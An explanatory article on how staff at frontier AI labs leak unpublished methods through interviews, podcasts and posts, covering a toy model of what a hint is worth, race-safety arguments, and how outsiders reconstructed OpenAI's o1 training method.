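# Informal disclosure of frontier AI methods through talks, podcasts and social media

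## What informal disclosure is and why it became a channel of its own

Informal disclosure is the release of unpublished technical knowledge through talks, interviews, podcasts, social media posts and private conversation. In artificial intelligence (AI), it refers to what staff at the leading laboratories (chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) intentionally or accidentally reveal about how they build their best models. In formal publication, by contrast, a laboratory sets out a method in a paper, a technical report or released code so that others can reproduce it. Interview remarks rarely give enough detail for that, but they may still help a rival decide what to investigate.

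Until 2023, the distinction mattered little in practice because the laboratories published most of their methods and a talk mainly advertised the paper.

### From publishing to withholding

Google published the transformer, the architecture used in nearly every large language model, in a 2017 paper that anyone could read and copy. Three years later, OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, still gave the model's size (175 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training) and the mixture of text used to train it.

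The break came with GPT-4 in March 2023, when OpenAI published a 98-page technical report that left out the model's architecture, size, hardware, computing power, training method and the make-up of its data. Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*, asked Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, why. Sutskever put competition first, saying the company did not want commercial rivals to replicate the model quickly, and expected safety to become a reason later, as models grew capable enough to do serious harm. Speaking to The Verge the same week, Sutskever put more emphasis on the danger of very powerful AI and said of OpenAI's earlier openness, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong" (reprinted in Fortune, 2023).

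Google DeepMind tightened its publication rules two years later. According to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Researchers found it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in Google's products or revealed commercially valuable techniques. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing. But according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, one of its researchers told the newspaper that releasing the transformer paper publicly would now be unimaginable.

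The publication rules may have led some researchers to leave DeepMind and take unpublished knowledge with them. Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff, told Nolan that DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki suspects that the rules made the laboratory less attractive to people who wanted to do open science. But the current and former staff whom Nolan interviewed talked about rivals' pay, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public, so the publication rules are only one possible cause.

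By 2026, leading AI developers commonly withheld technical details about their models. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of the most resource-intensive systems. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, probably more because some developers stopped reporting them than because models stopped growing.

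Scores for general openness have also dropped, though this comparison is less reliable. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rates developers out of 100 on what they disclose about data, computing power, use and impact, and records a fall in the average from 58 in 2024 to 40. Some of that fall comes from changes to the index. The team added new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. It also set a stricter standard for what counts as useful information, according to Stanford CRFM's project page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

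*超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on how rarely AI start-ups publish, quotes Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas as saying that a drug company can publish a finding and hold a patent on it, while an AI company often gains very little by disclosing an advance. Google patented parts of the transformer, but nobody paid for it. The report also describes a preprint by John Ioannidis of Stanford and colleagues, who looked for papers led by staff of 317 AI companies, each worth more than a billion dollars. Over half of the companies had none. OpenAI, with about 4,500 staff, had eight people with five or more qualifying papers. The count omits blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies now put much of what they release, so it makes them look somewhat more secretive than they are.

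The change has also affected outside evaluators who have inside access. In October 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI, worried about trade secrets, had sought significant control over what evaluators publish about their models.

### What there is to leak

Laboratories now guard what RAND, an American research organisation, calls algorithmic insights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines an algorithmic insight as a novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system's efficiency, performance or ease of deployment. The term covers both the idea and the code that implements it. It excludes the model's weights (the learned parameters), raw data, chips, and general knowledge that is already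 public.

Insights matter because they let developers get the same results with less computing power. RAND cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer two years behind the leader on methods alone would need about eight times as much computing power to match its results. The estimate is an average over the whole field, mostly from years when methods were public, and it doesn't measure the value of any single insight.

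According to RAND, how easily an insight gets out depends on four properties: size, access, medium and observability. A new prompt format can be explained in a couple of sentences, while a custom training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines, too many to pass on in conversation. Access means how many people need the insight for their work. A small research team can keep a trade secret to itself, but a technique for serving the model to customers has to be shared with engineers and operations staff as well. Medium is where the insight is held, which is often several places at once. A training recipe exists as code, as an internal document and in its developers' memories, so a thief can copy the files or draw the recipe out of the developers in seemingly innocent conversation, which security people call elicitation. Observability is how much an outsider can infer from the product.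 Anyone who tries a model that reasons at length before answering can see that it does so, but a subtle training trick may leave no trace.

RAND adds two properties that affect how much an insight is worth to a rival rather than how hard it is to guard. Transferability is how easily the insight carries over to other models. RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes a model towards answers that people prefer. A rival who had learned of it before publication could have improved every language model it trained from then on. Shelf life is how long the insight stays valuable, which depends on how soon a better method replaces it and how soon somebody else discovers it independently. Nothing better has replaced the transformer in nine years, but RAND thinks some insights give an advantage for only weeks.

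Conversation is a serious channel because an idea's value has little to do with its length. Participants in RAND's workshop pointed out that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism (which lets a model weigh every part of a text against every other part) is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. But an insight helps only a recipient with the chips, data and engineers to act on it. Tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down, probably spreads when researchers change employers and hardly at all through podcasts.

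### Channels, and five kinds of hint

A laboratory can hold back a paper by refusing to approve it, but its researchers still speak at conferences, recruit students, explain products to journalists and have dinner with friends at other companies. An employer can check the slides for a conference talk in advance, but not the speaker's answers to audience questions. A podcast may run for hours with an interviewer who knows the field. A post on X takes a minute to write, and copies can remain after it is deleted. Talks, podcasts and posts reach all follower labs at once, whether in Hangzhou or San Francisco, and leave a dated record that anyone can compare with what those labs did next. A private gathering reaches a handful of people and leaves no record, but listeners can ask follow-up questions.

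Kahn's interviews on the day of GPT-4's release show informal disclosure opening up just as formal publication closed. Asked how OpenAI had made the model invent fewer facts, Sutskever answered, "We just teach it not to hallucinate," which was no use to a rival. Two colleagues then disclosed more. A hint, unlike an evasion, is a single disclosure that makes some research directions look more or less promising without supplying the recipe. There are five kinds of hints.

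The most limited kind of informal disclosure reveals only that something works. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that he had used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing open problem about polynomial maps. Hammersley (2026), in *Frontier models, transparency and trust*, notes that the news came as a post rather than a preprint. The post had more than 39 million views within about a week. Rivals learned from it that a language model can help find such a counterexample, but learned nothing about how Anthropic had trained one to do so.

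Other hints show which of the hundreds of published ideas work. In a typical example, Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, told Kahn that the company had used GPT-4 to generate simulated conversations and other data, and had tuned the model on them to reduce hallucination. Self-Instruct, a paper by academic researchers, had already described a way to make training data with a language model when it came out in December 2022. Lowe disclosed that the leading laboratory used something similar on its best model and credited it with part of the improvement.

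A remark about what failed can be just as useful. Suppose a researcher mentions at dinner that a team spent half a year on a training method and then dropped it. Laboratories seldom publish their failures, so a competitor about to start the same project has few other ways to find out. The competitor still has to judge whether the method itself was flawed or the team implemented it badly.

Speakers sometimes give a specific figure or design choice. Lowe said that OpenAI spent about six months tuning GPT-4 after the main training run. A rival could use that figure to plan staffing and schedules. If it had spent only three weeks tuning a model that turned out disappointing, it might conclude that the short tuning period was the reason.

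The last kind of informal disclosure is the denial. In January 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the GPT-4 rumour mill "a ridiculous thing" and said the company did not have artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can. Followers could then rule out the wildest guesses. But denials deserve less trust than the other kinds of disclosure, because an executive with something to hide would say much the same.

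### The techniques that outsiders guess about

Much of the guessing since 2023 has been about a few methods. A language model first learns to predict the next word fragment from a very large amount of text, a stage called pretraining. Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model makes an attempt, a person or a program scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics and programming, a program can often score the attempt by checking the answer.

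Chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before giving an answer. Researchers first obtained it by asking for it in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. A reasoning model is one trained to work through problems at length in this way. OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024 without publishing its training method.

There are several ways to train such a model. Suppose it writes a twelve-step solution to an algebra problem. An outcome reward is one number for the whole attempt, 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is easy to compute, but it doesn't show which step went wrong, and a lucky guess gets full marks. A process reward model is a second model that scores each of the twelve steps. This gives more detailed feedback, but somebody has to supply step-by-step judgements to train the second model, and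 the first may learn to produce steps that score well without solving the problem. With tree search, the system writes several candidates for the next step, continues from the best ones and abandons those that lead nowhere. Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo used, chooses where to search next based on the results of many simulated continuations. These approaches need different data and software, so a team trying to catch up can lose months by building the wrong one.

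Mixture of experts is an architecture in which parts of the model consist of many parallel blocks, called experts. A small router sends each word fragment to only a few of them, so the model has far more parameters than it uses for any one fragment. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion for each fragment.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list it as an ordinary way to make a small, cheap model from a large one. A follower can also distill a rival's public product and gain some of its ability without learning the method behind it, which makes it harder to trace the follower's progress to a hint.

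### Why safety comes into it

A developer that reaches a dangerous capability first can hold the model back, test it for longer or wait for better safeguards. It loses little by doing so only during its lead time, the months before a competitor matches the capability. Suppose a developer has a nine-month lead. It can spend four months on precautions and still be ahead. If leaked methods cut the lead to three months, the same precautions put it behind, and the precautions that matter are then those of the developer that overtook it.

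Many people inside the laboratories want more room for caution. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, reports that in July 2026 over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who saw a widening gap between the power of AI and human control over it. Withholding a model over safety concerns achieves much less if a competitor releases a comparable one a few weeks later.

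Lead time does not guarantee care, because a leader can use it to go faster. Secrecy also has a drawback for safety, since researchers quoted by 许 complain that the scarcity of publications makes it harder for outsiders to assess what these systems do to society. RAND's researchers took no position on which insights laboratories should guard, and they described whether general methods should spread widely as a contested question. They also did not try to measure how much losing a particular insight would set its owner back, so their catalogue of leaks includes no estimate of how many months of lead a careless remark gives away.

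## How much a hint can be worth in theory

To match a rival's model, a follower has to find a method that works and then build it at full scale. A hint mostly shortens the search for the method. A toy model of that search, with invented but plausible numbers, gives a rough idea of how many months a hint could save and what that depends on.

### Searching four directions

Suppose a follower has four candidate methods. Exactly one works, and the follower has no reason to favour any of them. Testing a method takes three months, and the follower can run only one test at a time. The working method is equally likely to come up first, second, third or fourth, so the search takes (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 4 = 2.5 tests on average, or 7.5 months.

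Now a researcher at the leading laboratory makes a remark on a podcast that points to one of the four. Call the probability that it points to the right one r. The follower tests that method first, and with probability r the search ends there. Otherwise three methods remain, which take two more tests on average, making three in all. The expected number of tests is

r × 1 + (1 − r) × 3 = 3 − 2r.

If r is 0.8, the search takes 1.4 tests, or 4.2 months, which is 3.3 months less than without the hint. If r is only 0.1, perhaps because the speaker was bluffing, it takes 2.8 tests, or 8.4 months, which is 0.9 months more than without the hint.

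The harm in the second case comes from misplaced trust. A follower who knew the remark had only a 10% chance of being right would test that method last and finish in 6.6 months on average. Similarly, a reliable remark that a method failed leaves three candidates and shortens the average search by a month and a half, to six months.

With n methods instead of four, the search takes (n + 1) / 2 tests without a hint and 1 + (1 − r)n / 2 with one. The difference is (rn − 1) / 2, so the hint helps only if r is greater than 1/n, the chance that a random guess would be right. The hint has to be right more than 25% of the time with four methods, and more than 5% of the time with twenty. If r = 0.8, the hint saves 1.1 tests with four methods and 7.5 with twenty.

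The follower then has to prepare data, write training software and run the method at full scale. If this engineering takes nine months, the hint cuts the total from 16.5 months to 13.2, a saving of 20%. Even a hint that was certain to be right would leave one test and the nine months of engineering, so no hint about direction could save more than 27%.

A richer follower gains less, because it can run several tests at the same time.

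| Tests at once | Total without a hint | Total with a hint (r = 0.8) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5 months | 13.2 months | 20% |
| 2 | 13.5 months | 12.4 months | 8% |
| 4 | 12 months | 12 months | none |

A follower with the resources to test all four methods at once finds the right one in three months, with or without a hint. If it trusted the hint completely, it could run one test instead of four, which would save compute but no time. With r at 0.8, however, the hint would be wrong one time in five. Testing the hinted method first, and the other three only if it failed, would on average cut the number of tests from 4 to 1.6 but add more than half a month to the search.

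### What the model leaves out

Real followers have read the same papers as the leader and often favour one candidate from the start. If a follower already gives the right method a 70% chance, it expects to finish in 4.8 months, and a hint that raises that chance to 80% saves little more than two weeks. So a hint is worth most when it is both surprising and believable, but listeners tend to doubt surprising remarks.

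The same hint saves less time if it comes later, and a follower who has already ruled out two of the four methods saves less than a month. Other omissions are harder to quantify. Several methods may work, or only a combination, and a team often learns something from a failed test that helps with the next one. A hint can also shorten the engineering, as Ryan Lowe's remark about six months of tuning might have done.

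Nine months may also be too high an estimate for the engineering by now. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, describes a pilot in which people spent eight hours making a training script run faster. The pilot randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. One short task is weak evidence about a nine-month project, but if the ratio held, the engineering would take about five months, and the hint's share of the total would rise from 20% to 26%.

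The tests would probably speed up as well. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes in his newsletter Import AI (*Automating AI Research*, 2026) that the vast majority of people he meets at frontier laboratories now code entirely through AI systems. If AI shortened both stages by the same factor, the hint would still save 20% of the time, but that would be less than two months.

### Knowing that something works

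An existence proof doesn't favour any of the four methods over the others, so the formula doesn't include it. It affects the earlier decision of whether to search at all.

Suppose a follower has four candidate methods, each costing $10 million to test, and a working method would be worth $100 million to it after engineering costs. Before anyone has demonstrated the capability, the follower sees a 20% chance that one of the four works. Testing them one at a time would cost $37 million on average ($25 million if one works, $40 million if none does) for an expected return of $20 million, so the follower doesn't start. The search becomes worthwhile once the chance passes about 35%, and a rival's demonstration could easily raise it that far. The follower still shouldn't be certain, because the rival's method may not be among the four or may need more chips than the follower has.

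Followers can usually learn that a capability exists by using the released product, so an executive who mentions it in an interview after the launch adds nothing. If the executive mentions it three months before the launch, a follower who believes it can start working on the capability up to three months sooner.

Knowing that a method exists also gives a follower reason to persist. Tests in machine learning often fail because of a bug or a badly chosen setting, even when the idea is sound. Suppose a test of the right method has a 30% chance of failing for such a reason. A follower who keeps cycling through all four candidates then needs 12.6 months on average to find it. A follower who didn't know that any of them worked might reasonably give up after the fourth failure. Unreliable tests also make hints more valuable. A follower with a completely reliable hint keeps retesting the right method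 and finishes in 4.3 months on average. The hint therefore saves more than eight months, compared with 4.5 months if tests were perfect.

In *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the AI company Prime Intellect reports a test close to a pure existence proof, in which AI agents knew that a better method existed but had to find it themselves. The company gave 18 models the training script for a small language model and no internet access. The script needed 3,290 training steps to reach a fixed level of performance, and the best human entry had a claimed result of 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 in almost nine days, closing 82% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 came second, closing 54%, and most models closed less than 30%.

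Almost all the models found the same winning ideas, which resembled published ones, and they differed mainly in how well they ran experiments. Weaker models dropped a whole family of ideas after one bad run, and Grok 4.5 twice failed to benefit from a useful technique because of its own bugs. This suggests that a skilled searcher can make a lot of progress without being told where to look. The experiment can't show how much it helped to know that a better method existed, because there was no comparison group of agents who didn't know this. Anyone asked to speed up a training script would expect some improvement to be possible anyway.

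### Compact ideas and hard engineering

People who think that talk is dangerous point out that a great idea can be very short. The title of the 2017 transformer paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, conveys much of the idea in five words. Picking one method out of four takes two bits of information, the answers to two yes-or-no questions, and picking one out of a thousand takes about ten. A single sentence can carry that much. Finding out which method to name is the hard part. The leader may have spent years on experiments to do that, and the listener gets the result without having to run them.

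The benefit can also last, because a good method carries over to later models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore consider some insights strategically more valuable than the weights of any single model. A good method can also make up for a shortage of chips. They cite DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models rivalled leading American models on several benchmarks, reportedly with about a tenth of the compute and budget.

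Sceptics reply that the listener still has most of the work to do. Someone who had heard the title of the transformer paper in 2016 would have had to work out how to represent word order and keep the training stable, then write software to run it on many chips. Much of that skill is tacit, like the skill the sociologist Harry Collins found among laser builders in the 1970s. The listener also needs the chips. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes frontier progress mainly to growth in training compute, and only modestly to shared algorithmic progress and developers' own techniques.

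The same study found that technique matters much more below the frontier, where the compute needed to reach a modest level of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the study period. So a hint is probably worth less to a laboratory trying to catch up with the leader than to one trying to reach last year's level with little compute.

Experiments with AI agents give some support to the sceptics. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, used 19 successive speed-ups that volunteers had made to the training of a small language model. For each one, they gave an agent the previous record's code and asked it to match the next record. They scored the agent on the share of the human speed-up it recovered. If people had cut training from ten minutes to eight and the agent cut it to nine, the agent would score 50%.

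Without hints, no agent averaged more than 20%. OpenAI's o3-mini recovered about 40% when given pseudocode, an outline of the program in near-English. It recovered between 16% and 26%, depending on how the agent organised its search, when given a plain-language description of the change, the hint closest to what a speaker might give away in a talk. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with any single hint than with none, apparently because it tried changes that were too hard for it and wrote faulty code. The search model doesn't account for this, because under its assumptions a correct hint always helps.

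Those models were from early 2025. Current ones are far better programmers but still struggle to turn a known idea into a result. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper. Two models that had never seen the paper recovered at most 15% of that method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training. Newer models that had probably read the paper during training did better but still fell short, and one, Claude Fable 5.1, tried the published method and abandoned it after several failed experiments. Even when given the text of the paper, Claude Fable 5 didn't match the original score. A sentence from a podcast must leave even more work to do than a full publication does. A human team with experience and more compute would presumably get closer to the published result.

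A hint also leaves the follower without the leader's working system. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) models innovation races as a mixture of small refinements and rarer, large leaps. Those with direct access to the best existing solution can keep refining it, while outsiders depend more on leaps. Hearing which direction the leader took may make the leap easier, but the follower still has to repeat the refinements afterwards.

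In the search model's terms, the two camps disagree about how long the search takes relative to the engineering. With twenty methods tested one at a time and nine months of engineering, a hint with r = 0.8 cuts the total from 40.5 months to 18. With two methods and eighteen months of engineering, the same hint saves less than a month out of 22.5. Large laboratories can test many ideas at once, which puts them nearer the second case. A small group with few chips has a long search, so it has more to gain from a hint if it can manage the engineering.

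### Why firms talk anyway

Most laboratories have reasons to allow interviews even though these can erode their lead, and the most important is probably recruitment. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) observed in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that researchers prefer employers who let them publish and speak at conferences, partly because it builds their reputation with peers and future employers. This motive is probably strongest among the most capable young researchers, whom laboratories most want to hire, because they have the most to show. Now that laboratories publish less, talks and podcasts are among the few ways left for researchers to show their skill.

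Investors and customers want evidence that a company is ahead. A specific technical remark is more convincing than a boast, because a company without the technique would find it hard to invent such a remark. A public post can also win credit, because it establishes who got there first without the wait for a paper, as Levent Alpöge's post did for the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

Rivals can also gain by trading what they know. Suppose two followers have each ruled out a different one of the four methods. Each has three left and expects to need six more months. If they tell each other what failed, each has two left and expects to need 4.5 months. Both gain a month and a half on everyone outside the conversation, though neither gains on the other. In the 1980s, Eric von Hippel found engineers at competing American steel companies making trades of this kind.

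A company loses less by disclosing an idea if it can still profit from the idea when others use it. Bostrom's example is a mining company that invents a way to reach difficult ore. It benefits from its own deposits even if competitors copy the technique. A laboratory with more chips than anyone else is in a similar position. Copying also takes time, so the originator keeps an advantage for a while after disclosing an idea.

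The speaker's interests may still differ from the employer's. A researcher who gives an impressive interview keeps the reputation after changing jobs, while the company is left with a shorter lead.

### Openness and the race

Whether leaks are bad for the world as well as for the company depends partly on how they change the race between AI developers. When Bostrom wrote, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences. He asked what would happen if AI development became even more open, by which he mainly meant releasing code and publishing methods as soon as practicable. He thought this would probably speed progress a little, but he was more concerned that it would make the race closer. Developers with the same algorithms differ mainly in chips and data, so more of them end up near the front.

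A developer with a long lead can pause for safety work or accept a safer but weaker system, such as one that runs a hundred times slower. A leader in a close race loses both options, though it might need them. The more competitors there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

Bostrom also argued that openness makes it less likely that a small group will keep the gains from advanced AI for itself, and that it lets outsiders work on safety, which a project's own staff may be too optimistic about. He considered openness about safety techniques clearly good and openness about goals generally welcome. He suggested that timing matters for methods and code, because anything published long before the critical stage would have spread by then anyway. A developer could start open and close later, but its early openness would not be a credible promise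 to share the eventual benefits.

The case for openness applies poorly to informal hints, because outsiders need detailed information to check whether a system is safe, and a remark at a party doesn't provide it. A well-equipped competitor, however, may only need to know which research direction to pursue. Leaks about methods can therefore make the race between developers closer without adding much of the outside scrutiny that would help justify it.

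Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches a more favourable conclusion about openness, provided the openness is complete. In Gan's economic model, three laboratories compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. Each chooses how much of its compute to spend on making models more capable. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that sets one pace for all three, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not findings about real laboratories.

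The gap arises because a racing laboratory requires a larger cut in risk before it will wait. Under the common rule, one more month of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the accumulated hazard, a measure of total risk, by at least 0.25%, which is the cost of receiving the profits a month later. A racing laboratory bears only a third of the risk that its own speed adds, which triples the threshold to 0.75%. A month's delay also lowers its chance of winning the prize, which adds another 7.5%, so it will wait only if the delay cuts the hazard by at least 8.25%.

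If every laboratory immediately published all its findings about capabilities, all three would work from the same frontier. None could get ahead, so hurrying would no longer improve anyone's chance of winning the prize. Each laboratory's research would also advance the whole group and raise the shared risk in equal proportion, which brings the threshold back to 0.25%. The laboratories would therefore slow to the pace a common rule would set, even if no such rule existed.

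That result depends on conditions that leaks don't meet. Gan notes that some of the competition returns if labs publish late or keep some research private, and the model leaves out foreign rivals. It also assumes that working from the same findings makes everyone equal, but Bostrom expected differences in chips and data to persist.

The time saved in the search model gives a rough idea of how much less a leak helps rivals than full openness would. In Gan's calibration, a laboratory twelve months ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level. If one podcast remark saved both rivals 3.3 months, the leader's chance would fall to about 49%. The leader would lose more than a quarter of the time it could have spent on precautions but keep most of the reward for being first.

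## How followers worked out OpenAI's first reasoning model

OpenAI's o1, which the company announced on 12 September 2024, is the best-documented case of outsiders piecing together an unpublished method. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek and Moonshot AI each released a model that matched o1 in mathematics, with a report on its training. Between those dates, OpenAI's researchers gave interviews and talks about o1, and people outside the company collected their comments and argued about what the remarks implied.

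### What the announcement gave away

In its announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI credited the model's ability to a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm that taught it to use its chain of thought well. The company called the process highly data-efficient. On the 2024 AIME, a 15-question contest for top American high school math students, the older model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each.

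OpenAI also published two plots of o1's AIME accuracy. One showed accuracy rising with more reinforcement learning, and the other showed it rising with more computing power used on each answer (test-time compute). Followers could learn from these plots which family of methods had worked. They could also see that accuracy kept improving as compute increased, which matters to anyone deciding whether to fund a similar project.

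The announcement included several chains of thought from o1-preview, the early version that OpenAI released that day. In one, the model tries to decode a cipher. It counts letters, considers anagrams, tests substitutions and drops each idea when it fails, until it finds that each pair of letters in the code averages to one letter of the message. The samples showed what a good chain of thought looked like, including the dead ends. OpenAI otherwise showed customers only a summary of the model's reasoning, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons for hiding the raw text.

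But other details could easily lead a reader to conclude that a second model, scoring the first one's work, was a central part of o1. OpenAI reported that o1's AIME score rose to 93% when it generated 1,000 answers to each problem and ranked them with "a learned scoring function". For a programming olympiad, the company's system wrote many candidate programs and chose 50 to submit, partly with a learned scorer. It got 213 points, compared with an average of 156 when the submissions were chosen at random. These were ways of using a finished model in a contest, and they did not necessarily reflect how OpenAI had trained it.

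### Four explanations

Sasha Rush, a computer scientist at Cornell, gave a lecture that autumn called *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, in which he listed four "suspects" for the method behind o1: guess and check, process rewards, search in the style of DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero, and learning to correct. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, set out Rush's list in his newsletter, Interconnects, in a post titled *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*.

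If a model gets a certain algebra problem right one time in ten, under guess and check it would write a hundred solutions, a program would compare each final answer with the known one, and the model would train on the ten or so that were right. Process rewards would also give the other ninety credit for their good steps. With search, the system would try several steps and the model would learn to pick those that turned out best. For learning to correct, an engineer would take a wrong solution, add a phrase such as "wait, that's wrong" partway through, and continue with a right one, so that a model trained on the edited text learns to recover from errors. The four candidates resemble those in the search model described earlier, except that a laboratory could combine them.

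OpenAI wrote in its announcement that o1 learned to recognise its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when stuck, and any of the four methods might produce that behaviour. The sample chains were weak evidence against search, because each was one continuous text with no visible branches. But a commenter on Lambert's article pointed out that a laboratory could search during training and then write out the result as a single text, including the wrong turn and the recovery. The finished model would then produce the same kind of text without searching.

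### What OpenAI's researchers added

The most informative interview came out less than three weeks after the launch, on a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. In the episode, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, one of the hosts acknowledged that the guests could say only so much and asked how o1 worked in general terms. Akkaya replied that OpenAI had trained the models with reinforcement learning to be able to think, which the company had already said in its announcement.

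Brown revealed more when the conversation turned to games. Brown said AlphaGo had also played much better when given time to think, but it used that time for Monte Carlo tree search, which worked for Go but not for poker, the subject of Brown's early research. Brown liked that o1's way of thinking for longer was general. A follower could reasonably conclude that o1 was less likely to use AlphaGo's kind of search, though it might still use a simpler kind of branching.

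Brown then said the team had wanted a model that could backtrack, meaning notice a mistake and try something else, and had discussed at length how to produce this behaviour. Eventually they decided to try, "at least as a baseline", letting the model think for longer. Backtracking and self-correction then appeared almost by themselves, from what Brown called "such a clean, scalable approach". This account was not detailed enough to build o1 from, but it was evidence for the simplest explanation, guess and check, and against learning to correct, in which engineers put the corrections into the training text.

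Lightman was the first author of *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a 2023 OpenAI paper that reported that scoring each step worked better than scoring only final answers when choosing among a model's solutions. Outsiders who knew the paper had good reason to suspect that the reasoning model used such step-by-step scores, known as process rewards. On the podcast, Lightman recalled that the team had built "bespoke systems" for mathematics, and that a model from the new method beat all of them. He didn't say what those systems were or whether the new method borrowed from them. Still, his account suggested that a general method had outperformed more specialised ones at the company that had published the case for process rewards.

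Brown also said that science and mathematics problems tend to be like Sudoku, in that a right answer is much easier to recognise than to find. A follower could infer from this what sort of training problems to collect. One of the hosts asked whether the same method worked for problems whose answers are hard to check. Lightman answered by talking about how much OpenAI learns from seeing people use its products.

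The guests spoke more openly about how hard the work was. Brown said that scaling up a simple idea takes a lot of effort, and Lightman said that academics who join OpenAI used to be surprised by how many of its problems are engineering problems. Brown also said that much of the earlier research towards o1 hadn't worked out. A list of those failures would probably have helped DeepSeek more than the rest of the conversation, but nobody on the podcast said which parts had failed.

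On 3 October 2024 three other members of the o1 team spoke at an online event for OpenAI's forum. In the recording, *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024), Giambattista Parascandolo went through slides from 2021, when he had found that GPT-3 answered more sums correctly if he asked it to think first. But GPT-3 couldn't keep this up for long, and good examples of long thinking were scarce because people rarely write down their inner monologue. Reinforcement learning solved this by letting the model develop its own way of reasoning. Ahmed El-Kishky, who spoke next, described error correction and switching between strategies as emergent behaviours.

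Parascandolo's account helped clear up a misunderstanding. The week after the launch, CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, reported that observers thought OpenAI had trained o1 on step-by-step examples that people had produced. Copying that approach would have been expensive, and a follower who believed it was OpenAI's method might have hired hundreds of mathematicians to write out their reasoning. Rush's lecture included another OpenAI statement, which Lambert reproduced, that a model trained by reinforcement learning on its own chains of thought could do even better than one that learned from human-written chains.

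Remarks from colleagues in the same week shouldn't count as separate evidence. Suppose a follower gives each of Rush's four explanations a 25% chance, and thinks staff would be three times as likely to call backtracking emergent under guess and check as under any other explanation. One such remark raises guess and check to 50%, and a second, independent remark would raise it to 75%. But Brown and El-Kishky worked on the same project, and their remarks appeared a day apart, probably after the team had agreed on what it could say, so the second remark mostly confirmed that the first speaker hadn't misspoken.

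Mark Chen, then OpenAI's senior vice-president of research, gave a talk that a listener summarised in Chinese in notes on a National Taiwan University website. According to the notes, *Mark Chen 演講筆記 teaching GPTs to reason* (dated 25 November 2024), Chen surveyed published research on reasoning, including *Let's Verify Step by Step* and Tree of Thoughts, a method that explores branching lines of reasoning. The notes list drawbacks of tree search, including the amount of computation required and a search space that may be too large. The entry for o1 reads "RL+CoT", for reinforcement learning plus chain of thought, and doesn't mention step scores or trees.

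The contrast fits the podcast, but the notes are too short to show whether Chen meant to draw it. A listener could equally have concluded that o1 combined everything on the earlier slides. Chen was apparently guarded in the question session. According to the notes, when someone from the chipmaker TSMC asked about lowering costs, Chen replied that OpenAI was making models stronger and cheaper at the same time. The note-taker added a word after this reply that means roughly "empty talk".

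### Lists, lectures and translations

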